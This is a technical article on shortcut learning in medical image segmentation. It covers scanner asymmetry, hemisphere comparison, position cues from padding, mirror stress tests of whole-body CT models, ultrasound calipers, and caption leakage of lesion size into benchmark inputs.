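A scanner can also make a healthy brain look asymmetrical. *Left–Right Intensity Asymmetries Vary Depending on Scanner Model* (Arani, Weigand and colleagues) begins with a research volunteer whose MRI showed a bright area in the left temporal lobe. Doctors suspected herpes encephalitis, a dangerous brain infection, although the volunteer had no symptoms. Another scan six days later showed nothing abnormal.

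The researchers then examined scans of 1,753 people from 17 scanner models. The study that supplied the scans does not enrol people with acute brain disease, so consistent differences between left and right were probably artefacts. They divided each brain into 48 pairs of matching regions and expressed the difference in mean brightness as a percentage of the pair's average. On T1-weighted scans, a standard type of MRI, 14 of the 17 models had a systematic bias. Four made the left side brighter and ten the right, by up to 5.4 per cent on average. About a tenth of all the measurements for individual pairs exceeded 10 per cent.

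A 10 per cent difference around an average of 60 units turns two equal voxels into 63 and 57. That 6-unit difference is too small to trigger the toy rule alone. But if a healthy voxel is naturally 16 units brighter than its mirror voxel, it would raise the difference to 22, above the threshold of 20. On the other side of the head, it would reduce the difference for a lesion that is really 24 units brighter to 18, and the rule would miss the lesion. The direction of the error would depend on the scanner model.

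Three neuroradiologists also judged 30 scans for differences in the hippocampus, a structure deep in the temporal lobe. When the difference exceeded 10 per cent, they recommended follow-up or were unsure about it in 62.5 per cent of cases. Additional processing after the scan can correct much of the problem. It reduced the share of T1-weighted measurements with differences above 10 per cent to 0.08 per cent. A segmentation model that compares hemispheres may therefore behave differently depending on whether a hospital applies such a step.

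### Do ordinary networks compare hemispheres?

The examples so far are toy rules and networks that researchers designed to compare the two sides of the brain. Most developers use an ordinary U-Net or nnU-Net, which has no component for making this comparison. It could still learn the comparison from its training images, but no published experiment appears to show that an ordinary segmentation network depends on hemispheric symmetry.

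There is some indirect evidence that networks learn to use hemispheric asymmetry. Zhang, Zhu and Willke suggest that a standard U-Net may learn the relationship between asymmetry and tumours implicitly, which would explain why their larger networks gained nothing from having that relationship built in. Another explanation is that a large network gets enough information from the tumour itself without needing the other hemisphere. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. Weaker evidence comes from *Brain3D* (2026), in which attribution maps for a report-writing model sometimes highlight the hemisphere opposite the tumour.

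On stroke CT, by contrast, adding an explicit comparison between the hemispheres raised the score of Shah and Sundaresan's U-Net from 0.625 to 0.680. The addition should not have helped much if the plain network already made full use of that comparison, so the network was probably making limited use of symmetry. Even limited use could cause failures in some patients.

To compare the hemispheres, an ordinary network also has to receive both at once. nnU-Net processes large scans in blocks, and Shah and Sundaresan point out that a single block may not contain both hemispheres. If the blocks are 96 mm wide, none can contain both a lesion 50 mm from the midline and its mirror point, which is 100 mm away. A lesion 20 mm from the midline is 40 mm from its mirror point, so one block can contain both. Dependence on symmetry therefore seems most plausible for lesions near the midline and for scans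 such as early stroke CT, where tissue contrast is low.

### What training on one side of the brain can show

*Automated Lesion Segmentation of Stroke MRI Using nnU-Net* (Truzman, Lambon Ralph and Halai, 2026), a large stroke study, investigates why a model trained on one collection of patients had a median Dice score of only 0.002 on external scans. One possible explanation is that the model never learned to find lesions in the right hemisphere, because every patient in that collection had a left-hemisphere stroke.

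To check, they used another collection, ATLAS, with MRI scans of 655 people, most of whom had had their strokes at least six months earlier. They trained one nnU-Net on the 205 patients with lesions only on the left, one on the 224 with lesions only on the right, one on the 226 with lesions on both sides, and one on all 655. They also trained a model on 218 patients chosen at random. The external test set had 432 scans: 228 from the left-hemisphere stroke collection and 204 from a second collection, which had lesions on either side and more tumours than strokes.

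| Training patients | Number | Median Dice on 432 external scans |
|---|---|---|
| Left-sided lesions only | 205 | 0.744 |
| Right-sided lesions only | 224 | 0.750 |
| Lesions on both sides | 226 | 0.740 |
| Random selection | 218 | 0.739 |
| All | 655 | 0.774 |

The left-only model did slightly but significantly worse than the model trained on all patients. This was probably because it had less than a third as many training patients, since a model trained on a random selection of similar size did no better. The results were at least five times as probable if the three models trained by lesion side were equally good as if they were not.

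The right-only model is the most informative because more than half of its test patients had lesions only on the left, where none of its training patients had any. It still did as well as the left-only model. One reason may be that nnU-Net randomly mirrors scans during training by default, so the model will have been trained on lesions on both sides. With that default, the side of the training lesions seems to make little difference. Truzman and colleagues conclude that the original model failed for another reason, possibly the quality of its training scans.

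None of this shows whether the models compare hemispheres. The toy rule would pass the same test. It marks a voxel of 100 opposite a voxel of 60 whether the brighter one is on the left or the right, so a model that learned this rule from left-sided lesions would also find right-sided ones. So would a model that used only the tissue itself. The two models would give different results for patients with matching lesions on both sides, but the study does not report results for such patients separately.

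The model trained on two-sided lesions does not settle the question either, because lesions on both sides need not mirror each other. A patient with one lesion at the front left and another at the back right has healthy tissue opposite each lesion. Comparing the hemispheres would work well for that patient, and a model could learn to do it from many such cases.

### Changing the opposite hemisphere

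The direct test is an edit test in which the lesion stays the same and the tissue opposite it changes. A researcher could start with MRI scans of patients who have one lesion, well away from the midline, and prepare three edited versions of each scan:

1. Healthy replacement: different healthy tissue fills the region opposite the lesion.
2. Mirrored lesion: a reflected copy of the lesion fills that region.
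3. Displaced lesion: the same copy goes somewhere else in the opposite hemisphere.

The healthy replacement and the displaced lesion are controls. The first measures the effect of altering that region at all, and the second measures the effect of adding a second lesion. If the model compares hemispheres, its mask of the original lesion should shrink much more with the mirrored lesion than with either control. The toy rule would miss the original lesion only in the mirrored version, while a rule based on the tissue alone would mark it in every version. If the mirrored and displaced copies shrink the mask equally, the model may be reacting to a second lesion or to flaws in the pasted copy, and the test provides no evidence that it uses symmetry.

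The score should cover only the hemisphere with the original lesion. The pasted copy also looks like a lesion, so a model that marks it is not making a mistake, but scoring against the original reference mask would count it as a false positive. The researcher should also check that the network receives both regions in the same block. Otherwise, the predicted mask may be stable only because the network could not compare the two regions.

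A similar edit can test for false alarms. The researcher places a dark cavity in one hemisphere of a scan and checks whether the model starts to mark the healthy tissue opposite. As a control, the researcher places the same cavity elsewhere in that hemisphere.

The hardest part of this test is filling a region with realistic healthy tissue. *Now You Have My Healthy Attention* (2026) presents a network that fills gaps in brain MRI scans, partly by using the matching region on the other side of the brain. In this test, the matching region contains the lesion, so traces of it could end up in the supposedly healthy tissue. The network can exclude mirror regions that are blanked out, so the researcher could blank out the lesion too while the network fills the gap, then put the original lesion back. Even then, the filled tissue might resemble the other side more closely than real tissue does.

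Another option is to replace the whole opposite hemisphere, either with one from a healthy person or with a reflected copy of the hemisphere that contains the lesion. Both versions avoid a patch in the middle of the tissue but leave a seam along the midline. The reflected copy also produces a perfectly symmetrical brain, which no real patient has. Fresh infarcts are also difficult because they swell and push the surrounding tissue aside, whereas a pasted copy does not displace the tissue around it. Small or old lesions would be easier to start with.

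Because edited brains are artificial, the researcher should also compare the model's results on real patients with one-sided and two-sided lesions. A simple comparison of Dice scores would be misleading. In ATLAS, patients with one-sided lesions had significantly larger lesions than those with two-sided lesions, and Truzman and colleagues found that their models outlined larger lesions more accurately. A model would therefore probably score lower on patients with two-sided lesions even if it never compared hemispheres.

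A fairer test would compare individual lesions of similar size and age, grouped by whether the tissue at the mirror point is healthy or also diseased. Truzman and colleagues have already published their trained models, and neither the left-only nor the right-only model was trained on any of the 226 ATLAS patients with lesions on both sides. Those patients could serve as test cases for both models, provided enough of them have lesions that lie opposite each other.

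The same models would suit the edit test. In the one-sided training sets, the tissue opposite a lesion had no stroke damage, so comparing the hemispheres was reliable, but in the two-sided set it must sometimes have failed. If ordinary networks do learn to compare hemispheres, the mirrored lesion should shrink the masks of the left-only and right-only models more than those of the model trained on two-sided lesions.

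## Position in the image as a shortcut

No published study appears to have run that edit test on the two halves of the brain, but researchers have run similar tests on a simpler cue, a structure's position in the image. A mole is usually in the middle of its photograph, and the liver is usually on the patient's right. A model that relies on position may fail when a mole is near the edge or the organs are reversed.

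### How a convolutional network learns where a pixel is

A convolution slides the same small filter over the whole image, so a mole should produce the same response wherever it lies, except near the border. A 3 × 3 filter centred on an edge pixel extends past the image, and most networks use zero padding, which fills the missing positions with zeros so that the output stays the same size as the input.

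Suppose every pixel in a row has the value 1 and the filter adds each pixel to its two neighbours. Away from the border the result is 3, but at the first pixel one neighbour is a padded zero, so the result is 2. After a second pass the row begins 5, 8, 9, 9. The first two pixels now differ from those further in, even though the original image was uniform. Each further layer spreads this difference one step inward, and each step covers more of the original image as the network lowers the resolution. After the four halvings of a standard U-Net, one step covers 16 original pixels.

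In *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?*, Islam, Jia and Bruce (2020) found a surprising amount of position information in commonly used networks. In a larger follow-up, *Position, Padding and Predictions*, Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021) traced much of it to the padding. They froze a network trained on photographs and trained one extra filter layer to estimate each pixel's horizontal position from the network's features. The estimates had a correlation of 0.74 with the true positions, which fell to 0.38 without the padding. The extra layer applied directly to the photographs reached only 0.01.

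Position information can improve segmentation without acting as a shortcut. In another experiment, Islam and colleagues pasted small photographs at random places on a white canvas and trained networks to segment them. On the largest canvas, the network with zero padding had a mean IoU of 52.5 per cent, compared with 41.8 per cent without padding. The networks could not have inferred the correct labels from location alone, because every photograph was equally likely to appear anywhere.

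In many medical datasets, a pixel's location is a good predictor of its label. If nearly all the skin lesions in a training set lie in the centre of the image, nearly every pixel that the network can identify as near the border belongs to the background. The network can then lower its training loss by labelling all such pixels "background", whatever the skin there looks like.

### Skin lesions away from the centre

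Lin and colleagues tested this on ISIC2017, a public collection of skin-lesion images. They made a second version by cutting each image into quarters and keeping one at random, so that lesions often lay at an edge or in a corner. They trained a standard U-Net on the original images and another on the quarters. To see where each model failed, they divided the image into bands at increasing distances from the centre and computed the Dice score within each band.

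The model trained on the original images scored lower in bands further from the centre, and it labelled hardly any pixels at the very edge as lesion. The model trained on quarters scored about as well near the border as in the middle. Lin and colleagues therefore recommend random cropping during training, which has the same effect as the quartering.

However, cropping also enlarges the lesion and often cuts part of it off. When a quarter of an image is resized to the same 256 × 256 pixels as the whole, the lesion appears twice as wide. The first model was trained on few such images. Magnification is unlikely to be the main problem, because it is the same in every band, but cut-off lesions occur only at the border. A useful control would shift a whole lesion towards the edge without cutting or enlarging it.

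The experiment also doesn't show how much padding matters, since both models used zeros. Lin and colleagues expect that padding with mirrored or repeated edge pixels would weaken the shortcut without removing it. Measurements by Islam and colleagues support this. In a small five-layer network, the correlation between estimated and true horizontal position was 0.41 with zero padding, 0.22 with repeated pixels, 0.21 with mirrored pixels and 0.20 with no padding. Random cropping instead breaks the link between border and background in the training data, so it should help whatever the network's design.

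Lin and colleagues found that fewer than 15 per cent of papers on skin-lesion segmentation since 2014 used random cropping. Several other popular medical datasets also have centred targets. Vision transformers, a newer design that divides the image into patches, need no padding, but they attach a position code to each patch and so might learn the same shortcut. Lin and colleagues leave open whether they do.

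### Strong augmentation for a centred spinal cord

In *Optimization in Sparse 2D to Dense 3D Weakly Supervised Learning*, Hoareau, Wang and colleagues (2026) faced the same risk with MRI scans of 12 spinal-cord samples imaged outside the body. The cord was always in the centre, so a network could learn that the centre usually contains grey matter. They tried to prevent this with three strengths of deliberately unrealistic augmentation. The middle setting included rotations of up to 180 degrees and shears of up to 55 degrees.

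Spatial augmentation helped a two-dimensional nnU-Net trained on 374 hand-labelled slices, raising its Dice score for white-matter lesions from 0.631 to 0.743 at the middle setting. Hoareau and colleagues then used their best two-dimensional model to label 43,719 slices and trained a three-dimensional nnU-Net on them. The same kind of augmentation harmed this network, lowering its mean Dice score over all tissues from 0.772 to between 0.590 and 0.724. They suggest that the larger number of labelled slices had already made the three-dimensional network less likely to depend on shortcuts.

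Neither result is strong evidence about position, because the cord was also centred in the test slices, where a position shortcut would still have worked. The gain in two dimensions may simply come from more varied training images when only a few hundred are available, and the loss in three dimensions could come partly from losing a cue that helped on centred cords. Shifting the cord in the test slices and comparing the masks would be a more direct test.

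### Why whole-body models train without mirroring

Mirroring is the obvious augmentation for discouraging reliance on left-right position, and nnU-Net applies it by default. *TotalSegmentator* (2022), which introduced a widely used tool for labelling more than a hundred structures in CT scans, reports leaving mirroring out because the model could not otherwise tell left structures from right ones. *TotalSegmentator MRI* (2024) gives the same reason for leaving it out.

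Ordinary mirroring flips the image and the reference mask but keeps the label names. A flipped left kidney therefore lies where the right kidney normally does, but is still labelled "left kidney". A network can cope with this if it can use an asymmetrical landmark such as the liver, because the right kidney is still the one below the liver after the flip.

Isensee, Kirchhoff and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling nnU-Net for CBCT Segmentation*, argue that such landmarks are usually sufficient but the jaw has too few of them. Their model had to identify individual teeth in dental scans. On the 63 scans with the same field of view as the competition's test cases, turning off left-right mirroring raised the mean Dice score from 0.745 to 0.908. In their final set-up, turning off mirroring along the other two axes as well lowered the score from 0.910 to 0.894, so mirroring was evidently still useful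 where it did not conflict with the tooth names.

Leaving out left-right mirroring solves the naming problem, but the network then hardly ever trains on a liver on the left. In situs inversus totalis, the organs of the chest and abdomen mirror their usual arrangement. *Rare and Unusual Consequences of Blunt Abdominal Trauma* puts the frequency of situs inversus at 1 in 10,000.

Even a very large training set will contain few scans of people with situs inversus. Xu, Navarro and colleagues (2025), in *CADS*, collected 22,022 CT scans to train a model that labels 167 structures. If those scans were a random sample of the population, about two would show the condition. They also used an automatic filter to withhold the scans with the least plausible organ shapes from one of the models that produced the training labels. They acknowledge that such a filter may remove atypical anatomy.

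### The mirror stress test

Rassekh (2026), in *Mirror Stress Test of TotalSegmentator and CADS*, examined what these two models do when left and right are reversed. The procedure needs no reference masks:

1. Run the model on the original scan I to get the prediction P = f(I).
2. Flip the scan from left to right and run the model again.
3. Flip the new prediction back, which gives F′ = M(f(M(I))), where M is the flip.
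4. Compare P with F′ voxel by voxel.

If the model recognised organs by their appearance alone, P and F′ would be the same. For structures without a partner, such as the spleen, the comparison is the Dice score between the two predictions. For pairs such as the kidneys, the test counts the voxels that keep their label and those that receive the partner's label:

swapped share = swapped / (kept + swapped)

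lost share = 1 − (kept + swapped) / n,

where n is the number of voxels that the pair has in P.

Rassekh ran TotalSegmentator on 180 abdominal scans, 60 from each of three public collections, and CADS on 120 of the same scans. All the scans were of patients with tumours and were collected at one institution. For the kidneys, the swapped share was 1.000 for both models in all three collections, and at most 3.3 per cent of the voxels were lost. Both models still segmented the kidneys, but labelled each one left or right according to the side of the image where it now lay.

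The results for the unpaired organs were very different. The table gives the lowest and highest mean Dice scores among the three collections, based on the 120 scans that both models processed.

| Structure | TotalSegmentator | CADS |
|---|---|---|
| Spleen | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Inferior vena cava (the large vein to the heart) | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Gallbladder | 0.00–0.01 | 0.00 |
| Liver | 0.36–0.39 | 0.33–0.39 |
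| Stomach | 0.47–0.58 | 0.48–0.55 |
| Pancreas | 0.42–0.47 | 0.50–0.58 |
| Aorta | 0.77–0.79 | 0.74–0.76 |
| Colon | 0.85–0.88 | 0.88–0.91 |

Over all 180 scans, TotalSegmentator's mean score for the liver was between 0.36 and 0.40. Its scores for the heart and spinal cord, which lie near the midline, were about 0.90 and 0.97. The heart, spinal cord and kidneys serve as a rough control, since they show that the model can still segment some structures in a flipped scan.

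A model can score 0.00 on the spleen and still label a spleen in the wrong place. In the scan Rassekh uses as an illustration, both models put the spleen label over the liver and the liver label over the spleen. The liver may score above zero because it is large and extends across the midline, so part of it stays where a liver is normally found.

Most of the TotalSegmentator runs used its fast version, which works at 3 mm resolution, so Rassekh also ran the full-resolution version on 20 scans from one collection. The spleen again scored 0.00, and the liver averaged 0.27, lower than the fast version's 0.36 on that collection. The pancreas rose from 0.44 to 0.57. The two versions ran on different random selections of scans, so small differences between their scores may come from the choice of scans, but coarse resolution does not explain the spleen's score of zero.

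CADS confirms the pattern less strongly than its larger training set might suggest, because the two models are closely related. They had trouble with the same scans, with a correlation of 0.83 between their liver scores. Both build on nnU-Net and were trained without mirroring. The CADS collection includes TotalSegmentator's scans, and Xu and colleagues used models trained on TotalSegmentator's labels to produce many of the initial labels for the rest.

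The heart chambers, which only CADS labelled, were an exception. CADS swapped the names of just 2 to 8 per cent of the chamber voxels it found, so it identified the chambers by their anatomy. But it lost 62 to 77 per cent of the chamber voxels.

### What the flip can and cannot show

Flipping a scan moves the organs to the other side, but it also reverses their shapes and the order in which neighbouring tissues appear. A network filter that responds to an edge with dark tissue on its left may not respond to the same edge reversed. Some of the failure could therefore come from unfamiliar mirror-image patterns rather than location. In the illustrated scan, however, the model swapped the liver and spleen labels. This suggests that location matters a great deal, because unfamiliar patterns alone would more likely leave an organ unlabelled.

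Zero padding is also a less convincing explanation here than for skin lesions, because when nnU-Net processes an image in blocks, the edge of a block is not the edge of the body. The models could instead identify the side from the spine and the body's outline.

Because the test compares two predictions, it measures consistency, not accuracy. Two masks of the same spleen that do not overlap at all cannot both be right, so a score of 0.00 proves that at least one is wrong. The mask from the ordinary scan is unlikely to be the wrong one, because these models do well on ordinary anatomy. Xu and colleagues report a mean Dice score of 93 per cent for CADS on test scans with expert-checked masks. A high score is weaker evidence, because a model that always counts part of the duodenum as pancreas can make two predictions that agree perfectly and are both wrong.

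Middling scores are the hardest to interpret. When Rassekh ran a model twice on the same unflipped scan, the masks were identical, which rules out random variation in those cases. But Rassekh did not run a control edit, such as moving the scan a few voxels, so we cannot tell how much of the stomach's drop to about 0.5 the reversal caused.

Rassekh also describes a decision rule that failed. The rule, written before any of the runs, covered only paired structures, which excluded the spleen. It classed a case as "mixed" if fewer than 90 per cent of the pair's voxels kept their label and fewer than 90 per cent took the partner's. Too many mixed cases would count as a sign of trouble. But TotalSegmentator lost more than half of the voxels of the small adrenal glands, so those glands could never reach 90 per cent either way, even though nearly every voxel the model found had the swapped label.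 The rule therefore failed to distinguish missing voxels from confusion between left and right. Its verdict was "weak" for two collections and "positive" for the third.

Rassekh analyzed unpaired organs after the results from two collections were known. To check the finding, Rassekh wrote down a new rule before testing the third collection, requiring a median Dice score below 0.1 for the spleen and below 0.5 for the liver. The medians were 0.000 and 0.398, so the finding is unlikely to be a fluke of the first two collections, though all three came from the same institution.

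### Is reliance on body side a shortcut?

The left kidney is by definition the one on the patient's left, even in situs inversus, so using position to tell the kidneys apart is not a shortcut. A correct model should produce a swapped share of 1.000.

The definition of a spleen, by contrast, does not mention a side. One could still defend the models' use of location as real anatomical knowledge, like the comparison between brain hemispheres. Radiologists also expect the spleen on the left, and this is true of nearly everyone, not just the patients in one dataset. If a model missed the spleen in 1 patient in 10,000, its mean Dice score would fall by less than 0.0001, and the harm across a hospital's patients would probably be small.

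A radiologist who finds no spleen on the left will look on the right, but the models return a complete set of masks with no warning. Someone may then use those masks to measure organs or plan radiotherapy. The patient may not know to warn anyone either. *Partial Situs Inversus Complicating the Surgical and Diagnostic Course* notes that most people with situs inversus have no symptoms and that some learn of it only through a scan or an operation. It also describes partial forms, in which only some organs are reversed.

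Reversed scans can also come from faulty files. Xu and colleagues write that a collection as large as theirs inevitably contains some images with the wrong orientation. If the error swaps left and right, an ordinary patient's scan looks like a mirrored patient's, and the model mislabels even the kidneys.

Relying on side therefore seems to be a shortcut for the spleen and liver, at least in a tool that hospitals run on everyone, because it overrides the evidence from the organ itself and fails for patients the tool is supposed to serve. The shortcut affects few people, but its effect on them is severe.

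Rassekh suggests checking the position of the liver and spleen before anyone uses the masks. A person would have to check the scan itself. A program that checked only the masks could miss the error, because in the illustrated case the model had drawn a "liver" on the usual side. Comparing the volumes might work better, since a spleen mask larger than the liver mask would be suspicious.

### Swapping the names as well as the image

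Rassekh proposes label-aware mirroring as a remedy but did not test it. This method flips a training image and swaps the labels of all left-right pairs, so a flipped left kidney is labeled "right kidney". This removes the conflict that led developers to give up mirroring. The table shows the expected results for a patient with situs inversus, whose liver lies on the left above the left kidney. The mirror test supports only the top row.

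| Training | Liver and spleen | Left kidney |
|---|---|---|
| No mirroring | Misplaced or partly missed | "Left", correct |
| Mirroring, names kept | Probably found | Probably "right", wrong, if the model goes by the liver |
| Mirroring, paired names swapped | Probably found | "Left", correct |

*SynthSeg* (Billot, Greve and colleagues, 2021) is a partial precedent in brain MRI. It flipped training examples at random. At test time it also segmented a flipped copy of each scan, put the left and right labels back on the correct sides, and averaged the two results, which slightly improved the masks. Because the brain is nearly symmetrical, this does not show that the method would work for a liver.

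Some left and right labels should not be swapped. The left ventricle of the heart is the chamber that normally pumps blood to the body, whichever side it lies on, so swapping the ventricles' labels would teach the model a mistake. Training on both arrangements may not be enough for such structures. *MultiFlow* (2025) describes a model that labels blood vessels in MRI scans of people born with a single working ventricle. Although its training patients included some with dextrocardia, a heart on the right side of the chest, the model still sometimes confused the left and right pulmonary arteries, especially in patients with dextrocardia. The researchers attribute this to the mixture of arrangements in the training data.

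Label-aware mirroring could also reduce a model's accuracy on ordinary patients by removing a cue that is nearly always right, or improve it by adding variety to the training data. A developer could test this by training the same network with and without mirroring and scoring both versions on ordinary and flipped scans. If a scan has reference masks, the developer can flip those too and swap the left and right labels, to measure accuracy as well as consistency.

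Flipped scans would still only approximate real patients. In heterotaxy, a related condition in which the organs follow neither the usual arrangement nor its mirror image, the liver may lie in the midline and the spleen may be missing or in several pieces. Extra or displaced organs can also cause failures. *VIBESegmentator* (2024), which describes a whole-body MRI model, lists them among the model's known causes of error, with kidneys as an example.

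## Calipers, screen text and captions as shortcuts

People often add information to medical images. Sonographers place measurement marks on ultrasound images, and researchers building a dataset may write a caption for each image. A model can use this information as a shortcut if it is related to the outline the model has to draw.

### Measurement marks on fetal ultrasound

During a pregnancy scan, the sonographer finds a suitable view, freezes the image and places calipers on it, usually adding some text as well. Calipers are small on-screen markers, and the machine measures the distance between them. Hospitals store the marked images, so researchers mostly train models on those. But a tool that highlights organs during the scan has to work before anyone has marked the image.

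Lin and colleagues trained and tested a segmentation network on 3,775 third-trimester images with calipers and text, covering 13 structures in four views. They tested it on a tenth of the images, first as stored and then after software had removed these marks. The mean Dice score fell in every view after the removal.

| View | Marks present | Marks removed | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetal head | 76.97 | 70.85 | 6.12 |
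| Fetal abdomen | 82.06 | 78.85 | 3.21 |
| Fetal femur | 93.82 | 91.84 | 1.98 |
| Maternal cervix | 76.29 | 71.81 | 4.48 |

The drop was probably uneven across images. For the femur, the standard deviation of the scores rose from 1.79 to 4.87, so some images may have lost far more than two points. Lin and colleagues attribute the result to particular marks and words regularly appearing with particular structures. The position of the marks could also help the model, since a caliper at each end of the femur shows where the bone stops.

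They removed the marks by inpainting, which replaces part of an image with plausible content. The method comes from Mikolaj, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Removing confounding information from fetal ultrasound images*. Their software finds the marks by their yellow colour, enlarges the selected area slightly and fills it, for instance by interpolating from the surrounding pixels. They compared six ways of removing the marks and acknowledge that several leave visible artefacts.

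Inpainting the marks could lower a model's score even if the model had never used them. Calipers usually sit on the edge of a structure, so the software generates artificial tissue where the model has to find a boundary. A smooth patch on the skull might look like a gap in the bone. The training images also contained no such patches. Lin and colleagues do not report a control edit that could have measured this effect, such as filling patches of the same size elsewhere along the edge and leaving the marks in place.

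Sonographers tend to mark the best frames, so a model may do worse on images that never had marks partly because those images are poorer. Mikolaj and colleagues studied a classifier that sorts ultrasound images by view. It was right on 97.0 per cent of marked images and 85.6 per cent of unmarked ones, but a doctor also rated the unmarked head images lower for quality, with a mean of 2.92 out of 10 compared with 3.76 for the marked ones. Training on inpainted images raised accuracy on unmarked images to as much as 93.8 per cent and hardly changed it on marked ones. The marks therefore seem to explain most of the gap, and poorer images may explain the rest. On unmarked images from another country, training on inpainted images made no significant difference.

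### The frozen videos

Lin and colleagues found a better comparison in 110 screen recordings of examinations at one hospital. In each recording, the sonographer freezes the image and then adds the marks one after another. The underlying ultrasound image stays the same, so no inpainting is needed. The researchers ran their network on frames from the start and end of this process and computed the Dice score between the two predicted masks.

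The score would be 100 if the marks had no effect, but it averaged 89.07 for the head, 94.75 for the abdomen, 91.51 for the femur and 82.42 for the cervix. Flaws in the inpainting cannot explain these changes. They could still have a cause other than a shortcut, because calipers and text cover some tissue, and any network might draw a slightly different outline when part of an edge is hidden.

A second network makes it less likely that covered tissue explains the first network's instability. Lin and colleagues trained it on images from which they had removed the marks, then ran it on the same recordings. It scored 98.39, 98.53, 95.38 and 97.00. If the frames it received still had their marks, covered tissue can explain only a small part of the instability.

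The recordings show that the marks change the first network's masks. The comparison uses no reference mask, so it cannot show whether the marks improve them. As with the mirror test, two masks can agree without being accurate. On the original test set, removing the marks lowered the Dice score, which indicates that they were helping the network. Together, the two experiments make a good case that the network used the marks as a shortcut. They do not establish how large the loss would be in live scanning, because inpainting damage may account for some of the drop on the test set.

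### A reviewer's objection

The paper by Lin and colleagues appeared at MICCAI, a leading conference on medical image computing that publishes its reviews. One reviewer recommended rejection. The reviewer found both shortcuts fairly self-evident and thought it would be more useful to study shortcuts in real products than "artificially creating your own examples for demonstration purposes". The reviewer added that marks burnt into training images would cause alarm anyway.

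Lin and colleagues replied, "Our illustrations are not artificial." They pointed to figures in earlier papers where published models miss skin lesions near the border, and to papers on fetal ultrasound whose authors had not removed the calipers. The reviewer changed the rating from "reject" to "weak reject", and the conference accepted the paper.

The objection applies weakly to the caliper experiment, because sonographers had placed the calipers in ordinary practice and only their removal was artificial. It applies more strongly to the skin lesion experiment, where the researchers cropped the images themselves to bring lesions to the border. In both experiments, however, the researchers trained the affected networks themselves. A more convincing example would be a published model whose reported scores depended on a shortcut that nobody had planted for a demonstration.

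In November 2026, Nataraj and colleagues described a shortcut in the captions of widely used public benchmarks. It was much harder to notice than a yellow caliper.

### Captions computed from the reference mask

*MedCLIPSeg* (Koleilat, Asgariandehkordi and colleagues, 2026) presents a text-guided model that receives a caption along with the image. The model builds on networks that other researchers had trained to match medical images with their descriptions. It turns the caption and each small patch of the image into lists of numbers, then marks the patches that match the caption best. Koleilat and colleagues argue that such models are attractive because clinical descriptions are far easier to obtain than masks.

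With the normal captions, the model had a combined Dice score of 83.76 on familiar and unfamiliar datasets. With minimal captions such as "Tumor present", the score fell to 56.82. This drop might suggest that the model had learned to use medical language well.

A program, not a clinician, wrote the captions for colonoscopy and breast ultrasound images in *Exploring Transfer Learning in Medical Image Segmentation using Vision-Language Models* (2023). Poudel, Dhakal and colleagues needed thousands of captions and considered it impractical to write them by hand. The program filled in a template, taking the colour and shape of the lesion from a model that answers questions about images and computing the number, size and location from the reference mask. A typical caption is "one small pink circle polyp, located in right of the image".

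Nataraj and colleagues worked out the rule for the size word. If a is the share of the image that the reference mask covers, then

- a < 0.08 gives "small",
- 0.08 ≤ a < 0.30 gives "medium",
- a ≥ 0.30 gives "large".

A rule based on the correct mask reproduced 2,617 of the 2,633 single-lesion captions checked, and the other 16 lay very close to a threshold. At MedCLIPSeg's image size of 224 × 224 pixels, "small" means that the correct mask covers at most 4,014 of the 50,176 pixels. The model also receives this size information at test time, when its output is scored against the same mask. A hospital could not supply such a caption, because computing the size word requires the finished mask.

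The size words in several of the sample captions in the supplement to *MedCLIPSeg* (2026) were easy to miss, because the supplement lists only class, location, number, shape and colour as caption attributes.

The developers of LViT, an earlier model, wrote the chest X-ray captions for a collection of COVID-19 X-rays with the help of professionals and checked them against the masks. Each caption names the affected zones of the lungs, as in "all left lung and all right lung". The zones are not a fixed function of the mask, and the best simple rule that Nataraj and colleagues tried reproduced them for only 51.5 per cent of test images. But the number of zones increases with the area of the mask (a rank correlation of 0.89), so the phrase carries about as much information about size as the computed word does.

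### Editing one attribute at a time

Nataraj and colleagues call the size word or the lung-zone phrase the extent attribute. To measure how much of the captions' benefit comes from it, they edited the test captions for the published MedCLIPSeg models and for RecLMIS, a separately developed chest X-ray model. They kept only one attribute, deleted only one attribute, replaced the caption with one from another image, or used the uninformative text "a medical image", which they call the empty caption.

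The benefit of the caption, or text gain, is the mean Dice score with the image's own caption minus the score with the empty one. From it they calculated two shares:

share recovered = (Dice with extent only − Dice with empty caption) / text gain

share lost = (Dice with own caption − Dice with extent deleted) / text gain

RecLMIS, for example, scored 70.53 with the empty caption and 85.21 with the full one, a text gain of 14.68 points. With only the zone phrase, it scored 83.43, recovering 88 per cent of the gain (12.90 / 14.68). With everything except the phrase, it scored 76.70, losing 58 per cent of the gain (8.51 / 14.68). The share lost can be smaller than the share recovered because other words may repeat some of the phrase's information. A caption that mentions infection in both lungs already suggests a large area.

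| Test set and model | Empty caption | Another image's caption | Own caption | Recovered by extent alone | Lost without extent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kvasir-SEG, colonoscopy | 81.04 | 81.04 | 90.15 | 87.7% | 51.8% |
| CVC-ClinicDB, colonoscopy | 69.92 | 76.06 | 80.80 | 84.1% | 67.4% |
| CVC-300, colonoscopy | 65.32 | 79.49 | 80.84 | 85.9% | 67.2% |
| BKAI-IGH, colonoscopy | 54.55 | 73.75 | 79.16 | 92.0% | 77.2% |
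| CVC-ColonDB, colonoscopy | 59.17 | 60.96 | 71.89 | 98.3% | 68.2% |
| Chest X-ray, MedCLIPSeg | 60.24 | 70.67 | 83.41 | 90.9% | 63.4% |
| Chest X-ray, RecLMIS | 70.53 | 72.66 | 85.21 | 87.8% | 58.0% |
| Breast ultrasound | 71.73 | 59.50 | 85.73 | 30.6% | 57.2% |

On colonoscopy and chest X-ray, the extent attribute alone recovered 84 to 98 per cent of the text gain, and deleting it removed 52 to 77 per cent of that gain. When the researchers deleted the zone phrase from captions in MedCLIPSeg's wording and gave those to RecLMIS, the loss was only 43.6 per cent, below their 50 per cent criterion.

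The words describing a polyp's appearance helped the model little. With only the colour word left, MedCLIPSeg did worse than with the empty caption. Deleting the number of polyps removed none of the gain, and deleting the location removed 11 per cent. The earlier test with the word "rock" showed that the model did not need the name of the target either. The caption still had to make some sense, because "a zlorb region in the image", with a made-up word, recovered only 1.55 of the 14.02 points that captions added on colonoscopy overall.

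A caption from another image sometimes helped nearly as much as the correct one. Without a caption, the model marked an average of 12.3 per cent of each image from unfamiliar hospitals as polyp, almost twice the true 6.8 per cent. With another image's caption, it marked 5.7 per cent. Much of the benefit on those images therefore came from generally correcting how much the model marked, which does not require any description of the patient.

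### What the size word changes in the mask

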